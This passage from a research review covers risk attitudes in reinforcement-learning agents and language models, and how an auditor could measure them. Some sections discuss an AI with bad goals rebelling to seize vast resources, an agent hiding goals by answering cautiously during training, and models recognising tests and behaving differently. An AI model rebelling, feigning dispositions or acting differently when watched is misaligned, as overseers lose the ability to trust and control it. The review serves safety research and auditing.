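| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The more weight training gives to failures, the fewer methods the model keeps using. This weight rises with V, the baseline subtracted from each reward. Arnal and colleagues proved that a model trained on an older model's answers improves on the older model if V is below the older model's average reward. If V is at or above that average, the range of answers suddenly shrinks, usually to one, and the model can even get worse. They recommend setting V only somewhat below the average, because learning is slow when V is very low. Their intuition is that a model learns little from another model's mistakes, since it may never have made them itself.

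*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets the method, which looks optimistic, as a form of added imitation. Lowering the baseline by some amount adds that amount to the advantage of every stored answer, right or wrong. This is equivalent to adding some plain imitation of the older model, which keeps the new one from straying too far. With pass-or-fail rewards, lowering the baseline is closely related to shrinking the weight on failures (*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, 2026), so the same interpretation may fit both.

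Arnal and colleagues also trained versions of Llama and Qwen and report that the results support a low baseline. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) independently tested a version of the method on Qwen3-8B-Base. Average accuracy rose from 46.4 to 48.5 percent, but the gains were inconsistent across benchmarks.

Stale answers can also make training lopsided even when the weights are equal. *ASymPO* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that skip the usual correction for staleness. In these systems, an answer's contribution to the loss is its advantage multiplied by how improbable it is under the current model. Suppose a correct answer has an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one has −0.5. If their average improbabilities, on a logarithmic scale, are 1 and 3 respectively, the wrong answer contributes 1.5 to the loss in magnitude and the correct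 one only 0.5.

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies. One multiplies negative advantages by a fixed factor below 1, which they report made training much more stable. The other, ASymPO, divides each answer's loss by the answer's improbability, so both answers in the example contribute 0.5. The first remedy is meant to offset excess weight on negative advantages, but its settings alone would suggest built-in optimism. The stated weights of a training run can therefore be a poor guide to how unequally the model learns from gains and penalties.

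### What happens without the failures

When a model learns from its own recent answers, ignoring failures is usually what reduces variety. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary GRPO with a version that ignored all negative advantages. One task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Without the negative updates, the model's choice of next word became much more predictable, and it tried fewer distinct equations over the course of training. On mathematics problems, more of its answers ended in endless repetition when it was allowed to write at greater length. Under ordinary GRPO, answers grew longer and contained more attempts at checking.

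The proposed explanation assumes that each attempt within an answer fails with probability f and that the language model detects when an attempt succeeds. The probability that k independent attempts all fail is then f^k. If f is 0.7, one attempt fails 70 percent of the time, and four attempts all fail 24 percent of the time. Training on successes mainly lowers f, while making short failed answers less likely also raises k. More attempts help only if the language model is better at checking answers than at finding them. Extra length helped little on multiplication, which the untrained model could not check well.

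Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, tested a range of weights on failures while training models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems. Favouring successes quickly narrowed the model's choice of words. They attribute this to correct solutions resembling each other more than failures do, so reinforcing them pushes the model towards a few patterns. Favouring failures kept word choice varied, and the model improved quickly at first, but later both its reward and the share of problems it could solve at least once in 100 tries fell. The changes to its parameters had become concentrated in one direction, which apparently left it little room to learn anything else.

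Decugis and colleagues found no correlation between how varied a model's wording is and how varied its solutions are. They had more success with a weighting that changes during training. At the smaller size, it reached its best single-try accuracy 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting. If developers adopt such schedules, a finished model's training won't have a single asymmetry ratio, even a nominal one.

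### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Some training objectives score a set of attempts by its best member, which makes them risk-seeking by design, like the better-of-two read-out for distributional agents. If a gamble pays 0 or 1 with equal chance, the best of four tries averages 0.94. A model trained this way on graded rewards should therefore choose the gamble over any sure reward below 0.94, even though it will average only 0.5 if it later gets a single attempt.

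A softer version, which Decugis and colleagues list as log-mean-exp, gives good attempts extra weight without counting only the best. With many attempts, the value of a set approaches

(1/β) · ln E[exp(βr)]

For the same gamble and a β of 2, this value is 0.72. It approaches the average outcome as β approaches zero and the best possible outcome as β grows.

With pass-or-fail rewards, the common objective is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt passes independently with probability q, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k. This rises with q, so the best method for a single problem is the same for every k. But k does change how the model handles its own ignorance. Suppose answer A is right for 60 percent of questions of a certain kind, answer B is right for the other 40 percent, and the model can't tell which are which. With one attempt, it should always say A, which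 is right 60 percent of the time. With two, it does best to say A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent of the time on each attempt. At least one attempt is then right in 76 percent of cases, but each single attempt is right only 52 percent of the time.

The objective also changes which problems the model learns from. In one version of pass@8 that Decugis and colleagues describe, a correct answer gets credit only if the other seven attempts fail, and wrong answers get no weight. A problem that the model solves half the time yields exactly one correct answer in 3 percent of batches, compared with 38 percent for a problem it solves a tenth of the time. So when a model trained on pass@k does better or worse, the cause could be the focus on hard problems or the lack of weight on wrong answers, rather than a willingness to try unlikely answers.

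### Before and after post-training

Fewer studies measure risk attitude directly at different stages of training. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that their developers trained further to follow instructions. Each model answered a 13-question personal finance survey, on which higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. The paper also fits many kinds of utility function to each model's choices between described gambles and checks how often the best one predicts new choices.

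| Model | Survey score, neutral prompt | Cautious prompt | Aggressive prompt | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-trained | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 | 83% |

Under the neutral prompt, both instruction-trained models scored a little lower than their base versions, but all four models stayed in the survey's "average" band. The gap between scores under the cautious and aggressive prompts changed more, growing from 10 points to 27 for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen. Instruction training seems to have made these models slightly more cautious by default and much more responsive to the risk attitude specified in the prompt.

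An average score doesn't mean that a model is risk-neutral, although Wang and colleagues describe it that way. One question offers $1,000, a 50 percent chance of $5,000, a 25 percent chance of $10,000 or a 5 percent chance of $100,000. The last option has the highest average payout, $5,000, so a risk-neutral agent would take it and get the highest score. The score bands compare a respondent with other people, most of whom are risk-averse about sums like these.

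Further training doesn't always make a model's choices fit a utility function better. The best utility function predicted only 60 percent of the choices of a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, a smaller share than for the base Llama. Results from two model families also can't show which stage of training causes the differences between a base model and its released version, since developers change many things between the two.

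Wang and colleagues then tried to give models chosen risk attitudes. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not help, but fine-tuning did, especially direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers. After DPO towards a risk-seeking utility function, the instruction-trained Llama made the intended choice in 98 percent of new gambles. On a broader questionnaire, the trained models' answers differed mainly on financial risks and much less on health, ethics or recreation, so training on gambles may not produce a general attitude to risk.

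### Training on slot machines makes models greedier

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models to choose among five slot machines whose payouts the models had to discover. Training games lasted 50 plays and test games lasted 300. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter model before and after several kinds of training. UCB is a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to machines it has tried less, and the greedy rule always picks the machine with the highest average payout so far.

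| Player | Average reward | Picks the best-looking machine | Never picks the truly best machine after play 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 65.4% | 0% |
| Rewarded with the payouts | 1.01 | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Rewarded for picking machines with high true averages | 1.01 | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for copying UCB's choices | 1.05 | 97.0% | 9.4% |
| Fine-tuned on worked UCB examples | 1.05 | 95.5% | 6.2% |
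| UCB itself | 1.04 | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 98.3% | 25.0% |

All the models earned more after training, but they sometimes permanently stopped choosing the best machine. This happened in three to six of each player's 64 test games, so the differences between training methods could be due to chance. The overall shift towards greedy play is much clearer than those differences.

The model that learned to copy UCB shows how this can happen. UCB's bonus for a machine grows with the logarithm of the total number of plays, so UCB eventually returns to every machine. In its written reasoning, the trained model usually used the number of times that machine had been played instead of the total. With the study's settings, UCB's bonus for a machine played three times rises from 0.57 at play 50 to 0.69 at play 300, while the model's version stays at 0.34 until it plays the machine again.

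The result is the hot stove effect, and rewarding the models for good play made it stronger. Unequal learning from good and bad payouts is an unlikely cause, because the prompt gave the model each machine's average payout instead of the individual results. The machines' payouts were also equally variable, so the study didn't measure risk attitude. If one machine had paid a steady amount, though, the trained models would probably have looked risk-averse.

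### Training for caution on purpose

Thornley and MacAskill proposed making AI agents risk-averse as a safeguard in *Risk-averse AIs* (2026), and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) summarises their reasoning. An AI that turned out to have bad goals might have to choose between cooperating with people for a modest payment and rebelling for a chance at vast resources. If it were risk-neutral, it would cooperate only if people paid it more than the gamble was worth on average, which nobody could afford. But a small, reliable payment may be enough for an AI that values each further dollar much less than the last.

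These authors mean utility curvature and not asymmetric learning. Their target is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), in which x dollars have a utility of

u(x) = −exp(−αx)

with α at 0.01. The agent values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $38. The formula behind that figure is the log-mean-exp objective with the sign of β reversed, so the same mathematics can train an agent to love long shots or to avoid them.

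Suppose a successful rebellion would bring $1 trillion and a failed one would bring nothing, and people offer the agent a sure $500 to cooperate. A risk-neutral agent rebels if its chance of success is above one in two billion, while the CARA agent rebels only if its chance is above 1 − exp(−5), or 99.3 percent.

Unequal learning rates could not provide this protection. An asymmetric learner with a ratio of 0.38 also values the $100 gamble at $38, but because its caution is proportional to the stakes, it values an even chance of $1 million at $380,000. The CARA agent values that larger gamble at $69. Like the asymmetric learner, the CARA agent ignores its existing wealth. Dhoot and colleagues count this as an advantage because trainers can reward the right choice without knowing what else the agent owns.

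Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to seize vast resources, so the caution has to carry over from small gambles. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with hypothetical choices. They trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and then offered it prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the safe "cooperate" option about 2 percent of the time at the highest stakes. The rate afterwards depended on the method:

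| Training on low-stakes gambles | Safe choices at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked answers | 70% |
| The same, with some exactly tied options | 70% |
| DPO | 52% |
| Adding a signal to the model's internal activity | 39% |

The effect also appeared in other model sizes and families. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution carries over in part, but not reliably enough to serve as a safeguard. If its choices were independent, a model that cooperates 70 percent of the time would have a 97 percent chance of rebelling at least once in ten opportunities.

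High-stakes questions like this are also an imprecise test of the target attitude. In one question from the same benchmark, the model has $70,000 and chooses between two gambles. The first has a 14 percent chance of losing all of it and otherwise gains $28,000. The second has a 22 percent chance of losing all of it and otherwise gains $890,000. With α at 0.01, losing $70,000 is so bad that the gains hardly matter, and the agent chooses the first gamble. A model that had only learned to pick the smaller chance of disaster would make the same choice, though it might misjudge a gamble for $100.

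Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach a model a disposition rather than answers to gambles. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the CARA formula. The teacher was a copy of the model with such a description in its prompt, and the student was trained to match the teacher's word probabilities without the description. The student trained on 960 open-ended situations, such as planning a budget or responding to an incident, and never on menus of gambles with stated odds. The comparison models were trained on such menus, using three of Zhang and colleagues' methods.

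The character was more robust to changes in format, such as replacing numbers with words like "likely" or making the model act through a tool. On the two Qwen models, the best students took the CARA-optimal action 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for the comparison models. These students were the best of twelve versions, so their scores are somewhat inflated. On the two Gemma models, the comparison models did as well or better. One Gemma student was too cautious on every gamble near the point where a CARA agent would be indifferent, so it had learned to avoid risk but not how much to avoid.

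Statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than rules for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The amount of training mattered more than most details of the wording. General knowledge and reasoning scores hardly changed, but all four models became more inclined to choose immediate rewards. This could undermine the proposal, which relies on an agent valuing future payments.

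The caution carried over strongly to computing time in the Gemma models, and more weakly to lives saved and to a user's money. The weak transfer to a user's money is not obviously a failure, because the safeguard needs the agent to be cautious about its own resources, while a user may want it to invest their money close to risk-neutrally.

Even a perfectly trained CARA agent would rebel if it were almost certain to succeed, so the safeguard works only while rebellion has a real chance of failing. The agent also might not trust the offer. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that people won't pay the $500, it rebels once its chance of success is above 89 percent. A larger payment barely helps, because even an unlimited one would raise that threshold only to 90 percent. Someone with bad intentions could buy the agent's help for just as little money, provided it believed them. A cautious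 agent with bad goals might also wait until success was nearly certain, whereas a bolder one might fail early and reveal the problem.

An agent that already had hidden goals could also give cautious answers during training without being cautious about real resources. Both studies used hypothetical gambles, so neither tests for this.

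## How could an auditor predict and test an agent's risk attitude?

An auditor could predict an agent's risk attitude from its training, measure it from the agent's choices, or do both and compare. Researchers have tried many of these steps separately, on small agents, people or language models, but nobody seems to have done them all on one agent, making the prediction before the test.

### Reading the training set-up

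If an agent has a learned value function, its training code shows most of what pushes its estimates of gambles up or down.

| What to look for | Which way it pushes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on positive and negative errors | Towards caution if negative errors weigh more, towards gambles if positive ones do | Neuneier and Mihatsch's share-trading agents became more cautious as the weight on bad surprises rose |
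| Loss function | Squared error aims at the average; absolute error aims at the median, so rare prizes and rare disasters drop out | Rowland and colleagues' quantile agent missed rare extremes and took the worse path |
| Caps on rewards | Towards caution about large prizes and boldness about large penalties | Inference from the arithmetic |
| Read-out of a distributional critic | Towards caution if the agent acts on its lower estimates, towards gambles if it acts on its higher ones | Ávila Pires and colleagues' agent switched between a safe and a risky exit with the same network weights |
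| Minimum over critics | Away from noisy or rarely tried actions | Inference from the arithmetic |
| Feedback only for chosen actions | Usually towards caution | All 100 of Vivanti's Q-learners settled on the option that paid nothing |

These effects can add up. Suppose two critics learn about the 0¢/40¢ machine from separate pulls, each with an α+ of 0.1 and an α− of 0.2. Their estimates average 13.3¢ and fluctuate with a standard deviation of 5.1¢. If the agent uses the lower of the two estimates as its learning target for a door to the machine, that target averages about 10.4¢. An auditor who had read only the learning rates would expect the agent to choose the door over a sure 12¢, but it would usually take the 12¢.

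When the effects point in opposite directions, the list doesn't show which is stronger. It is then better to run the training algorithm on a few slot machines with known odds and see what values it learns. This takes little compute, but a large network shares its weights across many situations, so its estimates in the real task may differ from those in a toy problem. Even a built-in risk setting predicts behaviour only roughly. In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, for example, the "risk-neutral" agent was slightly cautious. An auditor should therefore trust a predicted ranking of agents by risk attitude more than a prediction of the exact sure reward an agent would accept in place of a gamble.

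### Why training records are less useful for language models

The α+ and α− with which a language model learns from its prompt are a by-product of everything it learned from text and later training, and nobody chooses them. The weights placed on successes and failures during reinforcement learning are a poor guide to the model's risk attitude, because they mostly act on pass-or-fail scores. When the model faces a gamble, an instruction to be careful can affect its choice more than any of these factors.

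Inferring an agent's training from its choices is no easier. Sun and colleagues found clear differences in boldness between companies' models, but they note that behaviour alone can't show whether the differences come from the training text, the architecture or the reward models.

An agent's risk attitude is easier to predict when the developer trained it in on purpose. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B towards two targets, one almost risk-neutral and one cautious, and its choices closely matched both. For example, an auditor could offer a choice between a portfolio with an expected return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 15 percent, and another with an expected return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 40 percent. A model trained towards the almost risk-neutral target should pick the second, and one trained towards the cautious target should pick the first.

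### A small battery of gambles

To measure what an agent has learned, an auditor can make it play each machine on a fixed schedule, with wins and blanks in exact proportion to their odds. If the outcomes were random, 12 percent of agents would never see a one-in-ten prize in 20 plays. The auditor then switches off learning and feedback, and has the agent choose between the machine and a range of sure amounts. The agent values the machine at the amount where it picks each option half the time. If the auditor can read the agent's value function, these choices are unnecessary.

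An auditor needs more than one machine to tell asymmetric learning from curved utility. The three agents in the table all value the 0¢/40¢ machine at 13.3¢. The first has an α− twice its α+. The other two have equal learning rates and curved utility. The second uses a power curve (the payout raised to the power 0.63, mirrored for losses), and the third uses an exponential curve, like the CARA function in Dhoot and colleagues' study.

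| Machine | True average | Unequal rates | Power curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 0¢ or 40¢ | 20¢ | 13.3¢ | 13.3¢ | 13.3¢ |
| Even chance of 0¢ or 400¢ | 200¢ | 133.3¢ | 133.3¢ | 19.2¢ |
| Even chance of 100¢ or 140¢ | 120¢ | 113.3¢ | 119.4¢ | 113.3¢ |
| Even chance of losing 40¢ or nothing | −20¢ | −26.7¢ | −13.3¢ | −26.7¢ |
| One-in-ten chance of 200¢ | 20¢ | 10.5¢ | 5.2¢ | 2.9¢ |

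Multiplying every prize by ten changes the risk attitude of an agent with an exponential utility curve, and adding 100¢ to every payout changes that of an agent with a power curve. Each test detects only one of the curves. An agent with unequal learning rates keeps the same risk attitude in both tests, but among agents that maximise expected utility, only a risk-neutral one does. So if a cautious agent's risk attitude stays the same in both, curved utility is an unlikely explanation. A distributional agent that acts on its worst outcomes would also show no change. The one-in-ten machine would identify such an agent, because at a CVaR level of 0.75 the agent values that machine at zero.

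An agent that is cautious only because of the hot stove effect would report the true averages in this table, since the fixed schedule prevents the effect. Its caution appears when it chooses its own plays. If it uses the softmax rule with a fixed temperature, its caution should grow with the size of the prizes, because larger differences in value make its choices more precise. If its estimates start at zero, it will also tend to be more cautious about gains than about losses.

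The auditor can therefore learn a lot by presenting the same machine in three ways: with plays the agent chooses, with plays on a fixed schedule, and with the odds stated in words.

| Cause of the caution | Agent chooses its plays | Fixed schedule | Odds stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal learning rates | Cautious | Cautious | Neutral |
| Utility curvature | Cautious | Cautious | Cautious |
| Hot stove effect | Cautious | Neutral | Neutral |

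Only agents that understand language can take the version of the test with stated odds. Even for them, the table's predictions rely on risk attitude having a single cause and the agent learning from each outcome in turn. A language model that reads the whole list of payouts and calculates the average may look risk-neutral in all three columns.

### Measuring the ratio from one indifference

An agent may have both unequal learning rates and curved utility. Bellini and colleagues give a rule that separates them using choices alone. It needs a sure amount whose utility is exactly halfway between the utilities of a gamble's two outcomes. Measured in utility, the formula for the learned value puts a gamble won with probability P at this share of the distance from the worse outcome to the better one:

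α+P / [α+P + α−(1 − P)]

If the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the halfway amount, this share is one half. The two terms in the denominator are then equal, which gives

α−/α+ = P/(1 − P)

If P is 1/2 at the point of indifference, the agent gives good and bad surprises equal weight. If P is 2/3, it gives bad surprises twice the weight of good ones, and if P is 1/3, it gives good surprises twice the weight of bad ones. The theory predicts the same P whatever the size of the prizes, so an auditor can test it by repeating the measurement with other prizes. If P changes, the theory doesn't fit the agent.

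The halfway amount is hard to find. Suppose an auditor assumes that this amount is 20¢ for a 40¢ prize, but the agent has equal learning rates and values money by its square root. The agent becomes indifferent when P is 0.71, and the auditor wrongly concludes that bad surprises count 2.4 times as much as good ones.

Bellini and colleagues use three fair-coin gambles to measure how unequally an agent weights good and bad surprises, without needing to know the shape of its utility curve. Take an agent with square-root utility that counts bad surprises double. The auditor first finds the sure amount that the agent values the same as an even chance of 40¢ or nothing, which is 4.4¢. The auditor then does the same for an even chance of 40¢ or 4.4¢, which is worth 12.3¢ to the agent, and for an even chance of 4.4¢ or nothing, which is worth 0.5¢. The unequal weighting distorts all three amounts,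 but the distortions cancel so that the first amount is always halfway in utility between the other two. Finally, the auditor varies the chance of winning 12.3¢ instead of 0.5¢ until the agent is indifferent between that gamble and a sure 4.4¢. This happens when the chance is 2/3, the correct answer for an agent that counts bad surprises double.

Bellini and colleagues propose this procedure for testing people in the laboratory, and nobody seems to have used it on a trained agent. To measure learning rates, the auditor would have to turn each gamble into a machine that the agent learns on a fixed schedule. If the auditor instead describes each gamble by stating its odds, the same steps measure how the agent weighs disappointment. If an agent's P is 2/3 for learned machines and 1/2 for described gambles, its caution probably comes from learning.

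A precise measurement also requires many choices. Suppose an agent has no curvature, counts bad surprises double, and uses the softmax rule at a temperature of 5. With a 40¢ prize and a sure 20¢, 100 choices near the point of indifference would place P between about 0.62 and 0.71. The ratio α−/α+ could then be anywhere from about 1.7 to 2.4, even if the agent's estimates had settled completely.

### Checking that a fit can find the right answer

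Auditors can also estimate α+ and α− by fitting a learning model to all of an agent's choices. The fit will return estimates even when they are inaccurate, so auditors should first test it on agents whose learning rates they know, a check called parameter recovery. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* gives the example of a simulated agent with a learning rate of 0.2 and an inverse temperature of 3. When a researcher fits the simulated choices as if they came from a real participant, the estimates should be close to those values.

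Ni and colleagues did this for two learning rates, with 1,050 simulated groups of 30 players. The fits recovered the rates well when they also estimated what each player expected at the start. When the fits assumed too high a starting value, some gave a larger α+ for players whose α− was larger. Wang and colleagues set every starting value to zero when they fitted language models' choices between planets. If an auditor added a second learning rate and kept that assumption, a model that started out expecting some gold would look more pessimistic than it is.

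Model comparison can also miss an asymmetry when the data have no noise. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* simulated 75 trials of noiseless mood ratings. When the ratings came from a model that weighted good and bad outcomes differently, the comparison consistently chose a simpler model without that difference. The study used ratings rather than choices, but an auditor could make the same mistake and conclude that an asymmetric agent weights gains and penalties equally.

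The learning rate for bad surprises, α−, may be especially hard to estimate. In *Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning Explains Human Choice Patterns in Decision-making Under Risk*, a study of 37 people, the fitted α− was less precise than α+ and often close to zero. In that range, small errors in α− can noticeably change the predicted value of a gamble. With an α+ of 0.1, an α− of 0.01 implies a value of 36.4¢ for the 0¢/40¢ machine, while an α− of 0.03 implies 30.8¢.

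A recovery check should also include simulated agents that learn evenly but have some other quirk, such as a habit of repeating choices. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) shows how easily a researcher can overlook a rival explanation. In the study, a language model wrote and improved candidate learning models for a task in which 386 people chose among three options and the best option changed every 15 trials. Some runs started from a model with two learning rates and others from a minimal model. The best model found had a single learning rate, plus gradual forgetting of the options a person didn't choose. It scored about 70 on people whose data were not used in the search, against 76 for the model with two rates (lower is better).

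The two explanations make different predictions. If people forget, then the longer they have ignored an option, the slower they should be to return to it once it has become good. An auditor could test an agent for this by varying how long it goes without playing a machine.

### Wording, order and reasoning

A language model's answer can change with the phrasing of a question, so an auditor needs to know how much of a measured difference is noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calibrates the test the way a laboratory calibrates a scale. The tester first measures the same model twice, which should show no difference, and then measures models changed by known amounts to find the smallest change the test can detect. If the test finds no change, the tester reports how large a change it could have missed.

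Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two traits and worded each question six ways. Because the six answers to a question are related, Kaplan counted them as one question rather than six in the statistics. An auditor could do the same with gambles. This method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the tested model, not from the AI judge that scored its answers, so asking more questions helped more than finding a better judge. A single score averaged over all the questions would have missed the main shift, which affected only some traits. An average score over a set of gambles could also miss a shift, because caution about gains and boldness about losses could cancel out.

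Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuned models could serve as reference cases with known utility curvature. For unequal learning, an auditor could fine-tune a model to imitate simulated players with chosen values of α+ and α−, then check whether the battery recovers those values. This second method is untested.

The order of the options is a bigger problem, because the elicitation rule relies on finding the point where an agent is indifferent. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same label more than 99 percent of the time. Buchanan and Foster correct for this by presenting every menu in both orders. Suppose a model scores option A 3 points higher than B when A is the safe portfolio, and 1 point higher when A is the risky one. Its preference for the safe portfolio is half the difference between these leads, (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point. The other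 2 points of the 3-point lead come from its preference for the label or position.

The correction works less well if the auditor sees only choices. Suppose a model always takes the first option unless the second is worth at least 3¢ more. Over a range of odds, it picks whichever option comes first, so it looks indifferent between the gamble and the sure amount. For an agent that counts bad surprises double, with a 40¢ prize and a sure 20¢, that range is from P = 0.60 to P = 0.73. The auditor could then only place the ratio α−/α+ between 1.5 and 2.7, no matter how many choices they collect.

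Auditors should also test models with and without reasoning. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the harmful share from 0 to 100 percent. When the model reasoned for a few hundred tokens before answering, it behaved like a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90 percent. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share rose. Kaplan's questions covered self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests, so it is still unknown whether reasoning can hide a risk attitude in the same way. If it can, an operator who turned reasoning off to save money would get a different risk attitude from the one the auditor measured with reasoning on.

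### Large stakes and recognised tests

The gambles that matter most are often too large or too dangerous to offer. An auditor can measure caution at several small stakes and extrapolate, but the result depends on what causes the caution. For example, the agents with unequal learning rates and with exponential utility are equally cautious at 40¢ but differ sevenfold at 400¢. Training experiments also suggest that caution about small gambles carries over only partly to huge ones. The auditor can ask about hypothetical gambles of any size, but the answers may not match what the model would do with real resources. As a compromise, the auditor can let the agent gamble with something it uses, such as computing time or its remaining attempts. These stakes are real, but an agent's attitude to computing time may not match its attitude to money.

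A language model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell transcripts of safety and capability tests from transcripts of real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For each of three companies, the newest model tested scored highest, so later models may do better still.

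Because Li and colleagues asked the models directly, these scores measure how well the models can recognise a test, not how often they think about being tested or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, also separates recognising a test from behaving differently because of it. In Kaplan's study, results on the questions that looked most like tests shifted as much as results on the others. Kaplan therefore found no sign that recognition affected the drift results, but could not rule it out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

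It is hard to predict whether recognizing a test would make a model seem more or less risk-averse. The model might act cautiously to appear safe. But Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences, and such a model might gamble freely.

Slot machines and lists of odds look like tests, and an agent may recognize them as such. An auditor could hide the same kind of choice in ordinary work, for example by letting a coding agent choose between a safe partial fix and an all-or-nothing rewrite. If the agent is cautious with the slot machines but takes risks with the code, the slot machines are a poor guide to how it behaves at work, whether or not it recognized the test.

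The auditor can check that such a task looks real by asking the model to tell it apart from transcripts of actual use, which should come from the same family of models. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real transcript explained 11 percent of the variation in how test-like it seemed, and that all the judges rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. A small value-learning agent can't suspect a test in this sense, but it may still have poor estimates for test machines that look unlike anything in its training.

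### Reading value and risk from internal activity

Kaplan also measured the fine-tuned models' internal activity, which changed steadily with the share of harmful advice even when reasoning kept the effect out of the models' answers. Internal signals of value or risk might likewise reveal a risk attitude that does not show in a model's choices.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning tasks in its prompt, then used a second network to break its internal activity into separate features. Some features closely matched TD errors, and interventions on them showed that the model used them to compute errors and action values. An auditor could use signals like these to estimate the asymmetry without relying on choices, by comparing how much the model's value signal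 changes after positive and negative errors of the same size.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for similar signals while models solved problems. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's activity whether its answer would be correct. The probe could do this using less than 1 percent of the model's neurons. In one model, switching off the top 1 percent of these value neurons in a single layer cut accuracy on mathematics problems from 75 percent to an average of 20 percent across the layers tested. Switching off random neurons made almost no difference. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. Other neurons tracked TD errors, with their activity rising when the model made unexpected progress and falling when it made a mistake.

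An auditor can't yet use these error neurons to measure unequal learning. Xu and colleagues trained their probe to match the true size of each error, so its output should be about equally accurate for good and bad surprises even if the model then uses them unequally. Their tasks also had correct answers and involved no gambles. In monkeys, how strongly a neuron fires after good and bad surprises only moderately predicts how much its estimate changes.

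In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma-2-9B choose between two gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. After each of 3,000 choices, the chosen gamble stayed and a random new one replaced the other, so the gambles the model liked best tended to stay longest. They then found the pattern of internal activity that best predicted these preferences. Adding this pattern to the model's activity made the model take more risks on four standard gambles, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. A pattern based on words about risk and safety had little effect.

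An auditor could use such a pattern to make models more or less risk-seeking and check that the battery detects the difference. But Zhu and colleagues chose which layer to change based on its effect on the same four gambles, so the effect may be smaller on new ones. All the gambles had stated odds, so the pattern may be unrelated to how the model learns from wins and losses.
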